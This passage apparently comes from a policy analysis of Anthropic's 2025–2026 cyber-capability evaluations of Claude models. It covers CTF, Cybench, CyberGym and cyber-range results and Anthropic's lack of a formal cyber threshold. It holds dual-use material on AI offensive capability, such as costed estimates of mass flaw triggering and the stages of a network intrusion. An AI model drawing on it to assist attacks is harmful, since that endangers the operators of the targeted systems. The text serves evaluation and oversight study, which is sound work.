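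Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no Medium challenge in network or pwn, the two required categories, so it did not meet the rule's condition. Three months later, with thirty attempts at each challenge, Opus 4 solved one of three Medium challenges in network and one of two in pwn, as well as some in web and cryptography. On the plainest reading of the rule, this met the condition. Claude Sonnet 4 did not meet it, because it solved no Medium challenge in either required category.

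That conclusion comes from comparing the two cards. Anthropic did not announce it, and the cyber section of the Claude 4 card does not mention the gate. There are reasons to be careful with it:

- The rule did not specify how many challenges counted as success. If Anthropic meant most of the Medium challenges in each category, Opus 4 fell short.
- The sets of challenges had changed since February. Anthropic had also begun to include public Cybench challenges in its category scores, so the success in pwn may have come from a public challenge. All of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pwn challenges were private.
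- One or two successes in such small categories are weak evidence of broad skill.

Anthropic did give Opus 4 some harder challenges, in web, cryptography, pwn and reverse engineering. It gave the same ones to Sonnet 4, which had not met the condition, so by then it was running harder challenges routinely instead of waiting for a model to qualify. But it had no Hard challenge in the network category, one of the two categories named in the condition. Instead, it tested Opus 4 with the harness on its large simulated networks, and reported only that the model generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

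So the gate probably had little effect on which tests Opus 4 took. But its disappearance shows how weak an informal rule can be. Anthropic could change, replace or drop it between model cards without telling readers whether a model had met it. Under a formal threshold, the company would have had to tell them.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew their lines

Two of Anthropic's main competitors set cyber thresholds in 2025. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, had two levels. A model reached High if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. A model reached Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without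 human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI required safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one cyber level. A model reached it if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

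These definitions are imprecise. Experts could easily disagree about which targets are "reasonably" well defended, and Google DeepMind's level requires the kind of expected-harm estimate that Anthropic said it couldn't yet make with confidence. A test score alone can't settle either question. But both companies had committed to deciding whether their models met the definitions, and OpenAI had also said in advance what would be required if one did. It is therefore hard to argue that nobody could have written a workable cyber threshold in 2025, though whether these were good ones remains an open question.

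### The case for a threshold and the case against

In May 2024, Anthropic itself made one of the main arguments for thresholds, that naming worrying results in advance would help protect its standards from commercial pressure. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the October 2024 rewrite, similarly objected that the new policy left too much to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release models. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail either. This commenter read the new policy as allowing the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only to accept or reject a report, which had to make a positive case that the model was below a threshold.

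The two were discussing the policy in general, and the reply is a fairly good defence of how the policy dealt with CBRN weapons, but it doesn't work for cyber. Because there was no cyber threshold, nobody had to write a report making a positive case that the model was below one, and the company's leaders had no such report to reject.

A threshold would also have given outsiders more to check. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, to document how it had met the stricter standard, and to have a third party review roughly once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. For cyber, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had consulted experts and run some tests, but could not judge whether it had responded properly to a dangerous result, because the policy did not prescribe a response.

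Anthropic was the main proponent of the opposite view. Its best argument, made in the Sonnet 4.5 card, was that many of the skills that help defenders are the same as, or close to, those that help attackers. A security team looking for flaws in its own software does much the same work as an intruder looking for a way in. If a threshold led Anthropic to block such work for everyone, attackers could switch to other tools, while defenders who relied on Claude would lose theirs. Biological weapons are different because no comparable group of ordinary users needs help with them.

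Dual use is a stronger reason to choose a cyber threshold's safeguards carefully than to have no threshold, because a threshold need not lead to a general ban. The ASL-3 standard of October 2024 already let Anthropic give trusted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions if it vetted them, controlled their access and monitored their use. Anthropic could have written a cyber threshold that required strong barriers for the public and used this exception for security professionals.

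A stronger reason is that the right tests are hard to choose. Anthropic warned in its October 2024 list of changes that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or flag a model long before it is really dangerous. Its experience with Claude 3 suggests the same problem, since the experts discounted the model's one published score. A badly chosen threshold can impose burdensome restrictions for no benefit or give people false reassurance.

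That argument was stronger in 2024 than a year later. Anthropic had presented the arrangement as temporary and expected to settle the thresholds and safeguards in a later version of the policy. By September 2025, it had run cyber tests on several generations of models and described three threat models in some detail, and OpenAI had defined two levels of cyber capability. Anthropic could by then have set a provisional threshold and openly admitted that it might be wrong.

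### Cyber in the policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which had been updated to version 3.4 by July, has a table of four thresholds, none of which is about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One concerns AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage with very serious consequences, and the last concerns AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

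The thresholds also work differently in the February text. Under the earlier versions, reaching one required Anthropic to raise its protections to a fixed standard. The February text separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic declined to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally because, it argued, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A cyber row in this table would therefore have bound Anthropic less tightly than a formal threshold in the 2024 policy.

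Anthropic also changed how it described catastrophe. In 2023 its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2026 it referred to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A large wave of ransomware might meet the 2023 description but probably not the 2026 one. An attack that brought down power or banking across several countries might still qualify. Anthropic did not give this change as its reason for leaving cyber out of the table, but it makes most of the harms in Anthropic's 2025 threat models harder to fit into the policy.

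In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a judgement about one model, since the February table contained no cyber threshold that could have required the restriction. Limited access was one of the measures Anthropic had promised to consider in 2024, so the looser approach still allowed it to act. But the table also contained no cyber condition that Anthropic had to meet before lifting the restriction.

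## How well did Claude solve capture-the-flag challenges in 2025?

Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply in 2025, so it had to judge each new model on its test results as a whole, most of which came from CTF challenges. Claude improved at these quickly. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just over half of the Easy challenges in Anthropic's main set and under a third of the Medium ones. In September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its biggest gains on Medium and Hard challenges but still solved almost none of the Expert ones. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 82% on the public Cybench challenges with a single attempt at each.

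### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February

Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 Easy challenges and 4 of 13 Medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These totals include seven tasks on networks and cyber ranges. The model had thirty attempts at each challenge, except on the ranges, where it had five.

| Category | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
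| Crypto | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Pwn | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Rev | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Network and cyber ranges | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

The model did best on web challenges, where its failures came mostly from weak general reasoning, not from gaps in its knowledge of web security. Anthropic took this category seriously because web applications offer criminals the largest target for attacks at scale. It also thought that a model could give real help with web attacks even if it succeeded only some of the time, since an attacker can often test an exploit privately, where failures matter little.

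Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three of the four cryptography challenges. It tended to fall back on weak brute force, trying possible answers one after another, where a specialist would look for a shortcut. But it was good at noticing when a problem called for brute force, and it would then improve a script over many steps until it worked. It solved none of the reverse engineering challenges. Anthropic called its ability in this area "severely limited" and found that it could manage only the most basic operations, such as searching a file for readable text.

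Pwn was the largest category and probably the most informative one. The model struggled when a program crashed without a detailed error report, and it had trouble deciding when to pursue one idea and when to try others. In one transcript, it worked around the missing error reports by rebuilding the challenge program to print its progress. It used the output to find its own mistake and produced a working exploit, then found a second exploit that it didn't need. Anthropic chose this transcript because it was interesting, so it shows what the model could do on a good run rather than how it usually performed.

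Anthropic also argued that a model would need to solve nearly all the Easy and Medium pwn challenges before it could meaningfully assist in cyber operations, because real software is more complex, changes quickly and resists repeated intrusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell far short of this standard, solving 5 of 13. The standard is less convincing for a model that works with an expert, who might gain a lot from a tool that finds the flaw in four programs out of ten.

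The model did slightly better than its predecessor, the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. It solved four more challenges in the main set, and 15 of the 34 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, compared with 14 for the older model. Anthropic also noticed that it was more consistent on pwn challenges that Claude could already solve.

Irregular later identified itself as the "expert partners" mentioned in the card and wrote that it had found the model "responsibly secure". Because the firm had designed and run the tests and analysed the results, its verdict is a useful expert opinion but not an independent check on whether these were the right tests.

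### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May

For its next two models, Anthropic added Hard challenges and again allowed thirty attempts per challenge. The challenge sets had changed since February and now included Cybench challenges, so the totals in the two cards aren't directly comparable.

| Category | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Opus 4 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 |
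| Web | Sonnet 4 | 10 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 11 of 15 |
| Crypto | Opus 4 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 |
| Crypto | Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 22 |
| Pwn | Opus 4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Pwn | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Rev | Opus 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Rev | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 8 |
| All four | Opus 4 | 22 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 14 | 29 of 54 |
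| All four | Sonnet 4 | 20 of 28 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 14 | 24 of 54 |

Both models did much worse on challenges harder than Easy. Opus 4 solved 79% of the Easy challenges, 33% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. But the pattern was uneven within categories. In rev, Opus 4 failed both Medium challenges but solved the only Hard one. In crypto, each model failed three of the seven Easy challenges and solved two of the nine Hard ones. Difficulty for people is evidently only a rough guide to difficulty for these models, and one success in thirty attempts may be partly luck.

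Opus 4 came closer to Anthropic's standard for pwn, solving five of the seven Easy and Medium challenges, while Sonnet 4 solved three. Anthropic had also loosened the standard's wording. In February, it called near-perfect scores on Easy and Medium challenges a minimum requirement for useful help. In May, without explaining the change, it wrote that "consistent success" was "likely" a minimum requirement, and it no longer gave a figure. Five out of seven, with thirty attempts at each, would arguably fail either version, but readers can no longer tell how much better a model would have to do.

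Anthropic concluded that neither model's cyber abilities posed a catastrophic risk. It considered the improvement roughly in line with the models' better coding and better ability to work through long tasks, and it expected later models to keep improving in this way.

The two models each solved 22 of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, so most of Opus 4's lead in the table probably came from the private challenges. The people who had watched the models work did not consider them equally good at hacking, despite the tie on Cybench.

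### How Opus 4 responded to failure

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short July post written with Pattern Labs, reported that Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach after a failure, whereas earlier models had often kept trying the same thing. Pattern Labs, now Irregular, published the full account. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* compares how three Claude models tackled the same challenges.

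One challenge was a website that identified logged-in users by a number anyone could guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved it. It focused on whichever file it had read last and tried attacks unrelated to the flaw. Sonnet 4 considered the whole site but seemed to work through a list of common web flaws, and it sometimes found the right one by trial and error. Opus 4 read the site's code and tested ideas about where the weakness might be. When one idea failed, it tried another.

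A second web challenge required the model to find a flaw, use it to extract a document and read the flag from that document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in under 1% of its attempts, Sonnet 4 rarely succeeded, and Opus 4 succeeded in well over half of its attempts.

Differences like this may not show up in a pass@30 score. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of at least one success in thirty, and a model that succeeds in 50% is almost certain to get one. Both would normally get the same credit in Anthropic's table, even though the better model succeeds five times as often. This may be why Irregular saw a "leap" between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 while their scores differ by five challenges out of 54.

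Some of the improvement came from following instructions better. The testers told the models to run several commands at once when they first examined a system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ran only two or three simple ones, so it started with much less information about its target. Opus 4 followed the instruction, got more information from each turn and needed fewer turns.

Irregular credited Opus 4 with "genuine security intuition", a quality Anthropic's experts had looked for in Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The remark suggests that Claude no longer clearly lacked this quality, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4 would have met the old ASL-3 threshold, because Irregular was describing much easier work.

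Irregular also found that small setbacks could still derail both Claude 4 models. In one case, Sonnet 4 tried to save a script in a folder that didn't exist. It worked out what was wrong and created the folder, but then dropped its plan and started on something completely different. The models usually picked the right tool for a job but then misread its output or gave it the wrong settings. Irregular wrote the challenges and selected these examples, and it did not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

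Irregular and Anthropic also reported different numbers of challenges. Irregular reported that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 of 48 (52%). Adding the network results to Anthropic's table gives the same numbers solved, but out of 58, which lowers the rates to 53% and 43%. Neither company explained the difference of ten. Opus 4 scored higher than Sonnet 4 either way, but quoting the 65% by itself would be unwise.

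### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Expert challenges

In September, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 private challenges across all four difficulty levels, developed with Irregular. It reported the average success rate for a single attempt, a stricter measure than pass@30, and published the results mostly as charts. Sonnet 4.5 beat every earlier Claude model, including Opus 4.1, Anthropic's previous best, from August. The gains were mostly on Medium and Hard challenges and were most noticeable in cryptography. The success rate on Expert challenges stayed near zero.

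That last result is the most reassuring one in the card, because Expert challenges require the kind of skill an APT might want from a model. But a model with a near-zero success rate on single attempts can still have a substantial chance of succeeding over many. If it solves a challenge 2% of the time, someone who runs it thirty times has about a 45% chance of getting a solution. Anthropic warned that longer runs, better supporting software and repeated attempts might reveal abilities that existing tests miss.

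Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* divides the firm's challenges into three groups: finding and exploiting flaws, simulated network attacks, and evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid detection by security systems. Evasion matters a great deal to a real intruder, but Anthropic did not list it as a category, and neither company gave a separate score for it.

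Irregular agreed that Sonnet 4.5 was better than earlier models in nearly every category and at nearly every level of difficulty. It found that the model struggled with challenges that required expert skill or a chain of complicated steps. In some cases, the model listed several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them, either because it had low confidence in them or because too many options sidetracked it.

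Irregular concluded that the model would give "only limited help" to a moderately skilled attacker, because it failed most of the hard challenges. This claim is more specific than Anthropic's, which was that the model was very unlikely to enable catastrophic operations. But the failures support Irregular's conclusion less than they seem to, because the tests measured what the model could do alone, while help depends on what a person can do with it. The model sometimes listed possible solutions without trying each one, and a moderately skilled attacker could try them. Testing the claim properly would require a trial comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

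### Rapid progress on Cybench

Cybench shows most clearly how fast Claude improved, because Anthropic tested several generations of models on the same 37 of the benchmark's 40 challenges. With ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of them (about 13), and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% (about 28).

Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten, although Opus 4.1 was only two months older and cost more to run. Anthropic later put Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score at 60%, so Opus 4.1 presumably scored somewhat less than that with ten attempts. Across different numbers of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 scored roughly 20 percentage points higher than Opus 4.1. As with the private challenges, the gap was largest on the Medium and Hard ones.

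As an example of the longer jobs the model could now finish, Anthropic described a challenge in which Claude had to extract malware from a recording of network traffic, then take it apart and decrypt it. Claude finished in 38 minutes. Anthropic estimated, without a timed comparison, that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour and possibly far longer. Anthropic also picked this example from among the model's successes. Still, taking malware apart as one step in a longer job was a notable advance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved no rev challenges in February, seven months before this model's release.

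Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the rise in Sonnet 4.5's scores, because the model also improved on Irregular's private challenges. It may have seen solutions to some of these public challenges, since Anthropic trained it on internet text from as late as July 2025. Anthropic attributed the rise to better coding, better reasoning over long tasks and some training aimed directly at security skills.

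Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench with one attempt per challenge. That was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's score with thirty attempts, though the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same challenges. The improvement matters most to an attacker who can't risk a failed attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Thirty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
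| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 35.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | – | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 76.5% | Over 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | – | – |

Anthropic published Opus 4.5's results on web, cryptography, binary exploitation and reverse engineering challenges only as charts. It again judged that the model did not have catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

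By February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve every Cybench challenge Anthropic ran when given thirty attempts at each, and it solved an average of 90% on a single attempt. Anthropic therefore declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it could no longer measure progress. Sonnet 4.6 also solved all 13 web challenges, all 6 in reverse engineering and 16 of 18 in cryptography. Its weakest category was pwn (exploiting vulnerable programs), where it solved 5 of 7.

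### Claude against human competitors

Anthropic also entered Claude in hacking competitions for people. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), this began informally when Keane Lucas, a researcher at the company, realised that PicoCTF, the largest CTF competition for school and college students, had started. He wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges, so he pasted the first one into Claude's ordinary chat website. Claude solved it immediately after he downloaded a tool it needed.

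Claude solved most of the challenges and finished in the top 3%. Lucas then entered it in several other competitions using only the chat website and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's best available model at the time.

In a post about these competitions, Anthropic presented them as another way to evaluate models, alongside public benchmarks and its own private tests. The challenges are usually new, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers, and the ranking directly compares it with people. Besides PicoCTF, Anthropic named the AI vs Human CTF Challenge and the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the latter, teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers, which CTF challenges mostly don't test.

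However, a ranking depends on who else entered. PicoCTF is open to beginners, so a place in the top 3% puts Claude ahead of most students who try hacking puzzles, which is far short of matching professionals. The best teams still beat it, and it left some challenges unsolved. A researcher also pasted in the challenges and fetched the missing tool. But Lucas gave Claude none of the special software that Anthropic uses in its own tests, so a student with access to Claude could have done much the same.

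Around the same time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than half of the private Easy pwn challenges that Anthropic's partners had written, even with thirty attempts at each. If Lucas used that model, as seems likely, a model can beat nearly all the entrants in a large student competition and still fail many of the challenges that Anthropic called Easy.

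## Could Claude find flaws in real software?

In a CTF challenge, the organiser plants a flaw and makes sure that players can find it. In real software, flaws are accidental and may sit in a few lines out of several hundred thousand, and some programs have no serious flaw. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude on real code with CyberGym. When given a short description of a known flaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could trigger it 28.9% of the time with one attempt and 66.7% with thirty. There was much less evidence that it could find flaws nobody had reported.

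### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into programs and watches for crashes. Developers had already fixed every flaw. The median project has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

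All the flaws in the benchmark are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These errors are common and often dangerous, but the benchmark leaves out logic errors, weak encryption and most website flaws. It also can't show whether a model would notice flaws that fuzzing misses, because a fuzzing service first found every flaw it includes.

In the main task, the model receives a program's code from before a flaw was fixed, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The description gives the flaw's type, cause and rough location. The model must then produce an input that triggers the flaw, such as a malformed image file. It can submit an input, read the program's output and try again.

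To score the result, the testers run the input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are added checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. If only the unpatched version crashes, the model has reproduced the described flaw. If the patched version crashes, the input has triggered a problem that the patch did not fix, and CyberGym counts this separately as a possible new flaw. Unlike the scoring of Claude 3's discovery tasks, this scoring does not depend on experts reading transcripts.

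OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in about 9% of tasks when it had the description, but in only 3.5% when Wang and colleagues withheld it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, tests the whole job from discovering a flaw to patching it, using 920 flaws in 139 projects.

Still, reproducing a known flaw is useful. Public reports often omit an input that triggers the flaw. Defenders need such an input to confirm the report and test a fix, and attackers can use one as a starting point against people who haven't installed the patch. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

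### How often Claude triggered the described flaw

For single attempts, Anthropic limited Sonnet 4.5 to $2 of model use, the same limit as on CyberGym's public leaderboard. The model could process up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When it had used 180,000, the software summarised the work so far so that the model could continue from the summary. This could happen up to ten times.

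| Model | One attempt | Thirty attempts | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | Chart only | CyberGym's developers (one attempt) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Chart only | CyberGym's developers (one attempt) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Chart only | Chart only | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 66.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6% | – | Anthropic |

Anthropic also ran the three older models but published their scores only as charts. Sonnet 4 scored higher in Anthropic's tests than in those run by CyberGym's developers, which Anthropic attributed to better supporting software and looser token limits. The increase from 17.9% to 28.9% therefore overstates how much the model improved. Sonnet 4.5 still beat all three older models in Anthropic's tests, with one attempt and with thirty, even though Opus 4.1 ran without a spending limit.

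The Opus 4.5 score, from Anthropic's November card, is the average of five runs through 1,505 of the tasks. Anthropic did not mention a spending limit for this test, so a bigger budget may explain some of the gain over Sonnet 4.5. Even so, by the end of 2025 Claude could trigger about half of these flaws on the first attempt.

Sonnet 4.5 could also handle more complicated inputs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time on flaws whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes. These make up 65.7% of the flaws. Sonnet 4.5 triggered 66.7% of all the flaws in thirty attempts, so even if it triggered every flaw with a shorter input, it must also have triggered about half of those with longer inputs.

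Memorisation is harder to rule out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on flaws disclosed after its training data ended (12.5% of 88) as on older ones (11.9% of 1,419), which is good evidence that it was not just remembering answers. The same comparison isn't possible for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, because the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, before the end of their training data (July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5 and May 2025 for Opus 4.5).

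### What the attempts cost

When Anthropic relaxed the spending limit for the thirty-attempt test, Sonnet 4.5's attempts cost $1.53 on average. Successful attempts cost an average of $0.81 because the model finished them sooner.

The full cost of a success is higher than $0.81 because failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt costs $1.53 and works 28.9% of the time, each flaw triggered costs about $5.30. Making all thirty attempts at every flaw would cost about $69 for each one triggered, including the money spent on the third of flaws that are never triggered. In practice it would cost less, since a user could stop after the first success.

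Thirty attempts at each of the 1,507 flaws would therefore cost about $69,000 and trigger around 1,000 of them. At five hours per flaw, a human expert would need about 5,000 hours to trigger that many, or two and a half years of full-time work. The comparison is rough, because the five-hour estimate comes from different flaws and the $69,000 excludes the labor of setting up the programs and studying the results. But at these prices, a criminal group could afford to try many flaws and keep only the ones that worked.

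Trying a different model may also help more than repeating the same one. The best of the eleven models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks, but 27.2% were solved by at least one model.

### Did newer models find fewer new flaws?

CyberGym's second measure counts inputs that crash the patched version. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 produced such an input in 5% of cases with a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4 on the public leaderboard. With thirty attempts, it did so in over 33% of "projects", though Anthropic probably meant tasks, since CyberGym scores each task separately and many tasks come from the same project. If so, the same new flaw could count several times.

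In the card, however, Anthropic reported that newer models were less likely than older ones to trigger a different flaw when given thirty attempts. In its post on the same tests, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5, given thirty attempts, "dramatically outstrips" Sonnet 4's performance. Both statements can be true if the post compares thirty attempts by Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt by Sonnet 4.

Anthropic attributes the decline to newer models being better at finding the flaw they are told to find, so they stumble on others less often. This makes sense, because the task is to find one particular flaw and a different crash is usually an accident. A model that always found its target flaw would score zero on the second measure, however good it was at finding new flaws.

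Tests of models that were given no target also provide some evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and asked them to find whatever they could. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. GPT-5 had also been much better at reproducing described flaws, but two models are too few to establish that models better at reproducing flaws also find more new ones when that is the goal.

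But better aim may not explain the whole decline. If a model triggers a different flaw in a fixed share of the attempts that miss the target, accidental finds should have fallen by roughly 13%, because Sonnet 4 missed in about 82% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in about 71%. That could lower the rate from 40% to 35%, but not from 60% to 35%. The drop could be larger if the newer model improved most on the tasks where older ones often triggered a different flaw. Better aim should also have lowered the single-attempt rate, which instead rose from 2% to 5%, although the different test set-ups may account for that.

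Anthropic could have tested its explanation by running each Claude model without the descriptions, a setting that CyberGym already offers. It reported no such results in the card. The decline is therefore weak evidence that Claude was getting worse at finding new flaws, and the 33% is only slightly stronger evidence that Claude was good at finding them.

### What a crash does not prove

Anthropic called the flaws in the second measure "previously-undiscovered" in its post and "distinct" in the card. "Distinct" is more accurate, because a crash in the patched version shows only that the program still had a problem on the day of the patch. Someone may have already reported that problem, or fixed it since.

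Wang and colleagues checked how many of these crashes revealed new flaws. The models they tested had produced 759 inputs that crashed patched versions, and 35 of those still crashed the latest version. After studying the causes and removing duplicates, the researchers had nine previously unreported flaws (ten in the paper's introduction). These came from only about 1% of the crashes and had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. In another 18 cases, the developers had not completely fixed the original flaw, so the model had found the flaw it was told to find.

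If the same proportion held for Sonnet 4.5, new crashes in a third of CyberGym's tasks would reveal only about six unknown flaws. This is a very rough guess, since Claude's crashes may be more or less likely to reveal such flaws than those of the other models. But when Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 sort through 197 crashes from its CyberGym runs, the model picked out a similarly small number, six, as strong candidates.

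A crash doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, either. The sanitizers stop the program as soon as it misuses memory, while an ordinary copy might keep running or close. An image viewer that closes when it opens a broken file is a nuisance, but an attacker usually wants to steal data or take control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, noting that a triggering input shows that a bug is reachable but not that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

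ExploitGym, a follow-up to CyberGym, tests this harder step. The model starts with a known flaw and information on how to trigger it, and must use the flaw to run code it has no permission to run. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this with the intended flaw in 15 of 898 tasks, or under 2%, with two hours per task and some common defences switched off. The same model scored 67% on CyberGym (*Section 3*). The two benchmarks use different sets of flaws, but a gap this large suggests that triggering a flaw is often the easier part. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the Claude models of 2025 would probably have done no better. An attacker who used one of them to produce a crash would usually still have needed the skill to turn it into a working attack.

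That has since begun to change. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of the same 898 tasks.

Later models have also found many previously unknown flaws. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. The news aggregator daily.dev's summary of a later Anthropic update gives an estimated 6,202 high-severity or critical flaws from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, with a true-positive rate of 90.6% after independent review.

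## Could Claude break into a network without human help?

In 2025, Claude could break into only some simulated, undefended networks without human help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every small network challenge Anthropic gave it in February, and Claude Opus 4 solved two of four in May. By September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make progress on four of nine large cyber ranges using ordinary security tools, while earlier models had mostly depended on a toolkit that did the technical work for them. Anthropic saw its failure to make progress on the other five as evidence that the model could not yet run a whole attack by itself.

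### Why network tests counted most

Exploiting a flaw usually gets an intruder into one machine, but the data worth stealing is often on another. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The attackers got into two public web servers through a flaw made public two months earlier. On one server they found login details in plain text, which let them into databases on a separate network, and they copied personal data from 48 of them. None of these steps was especially clever, but the attackers had to complete all of them to do this damage.

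Anthropic built its network tests around the same steps: finding out what is on a network, getting in, moving from machine to machine and taking data. A model that could do all this alone would provide much of the skilled labour that an unsophisticated group lacks, whereas a cryptography puzzle tests one step at most. Anthropic therefore treated network results as its main sign of catastrophic risk and considered "any success significant". It thought that a success after many attempts might not help a novice, who needs the model to do everything. But it also thought an expert could still benefit from a model that explores a network and tests ideas unsupervised.

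### The small network challenges

The smaller tests were four challenges, each with several connected machines. The models had up to thirty attempts at each.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble linking several steps together, though it might have succeeded with detailed guidance. The model failed all 30 attempts at each of four challenges, which is fairly strong evidence that it couldn't solve them. If it had a 2.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 120 attempts.

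In May, Anthropic reported the first time a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance. This was a real change, but the table doesn't show how large it was. The mix of Easy and Medium challenges differs between the two cards, so Anthropic had either replaced a challenge or changed its rating. The pass@30 scores also don't show how often Opus 4 solved its two challenges.

### What the Incalmo harness does

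The cyber ranges are much larger than these challenges. They came from a research project by Carnegie Mellon University and Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in hacking competitions. The project also produced Incalmo, the harness that Anthropic used in its range tests until Sonnet 4.5.

Singer and colleagues first studied how models failed when they had to type every command themselves. The best setup they tried was a command line with a prompt that an expert at a leading AI company had helped write. On the two networks where this setup did best, between 47% and 90% of the models' actions were irrelevant to any workable attack. Of the relevant actions, 6% to 41% contained errors, and one early error could keep a model from finding anything that lay beyond it. The models also couldn't reliably control the machines they broke into. Long command outputs piled up in their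 working memory, which probably made it harder to follow a plan. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

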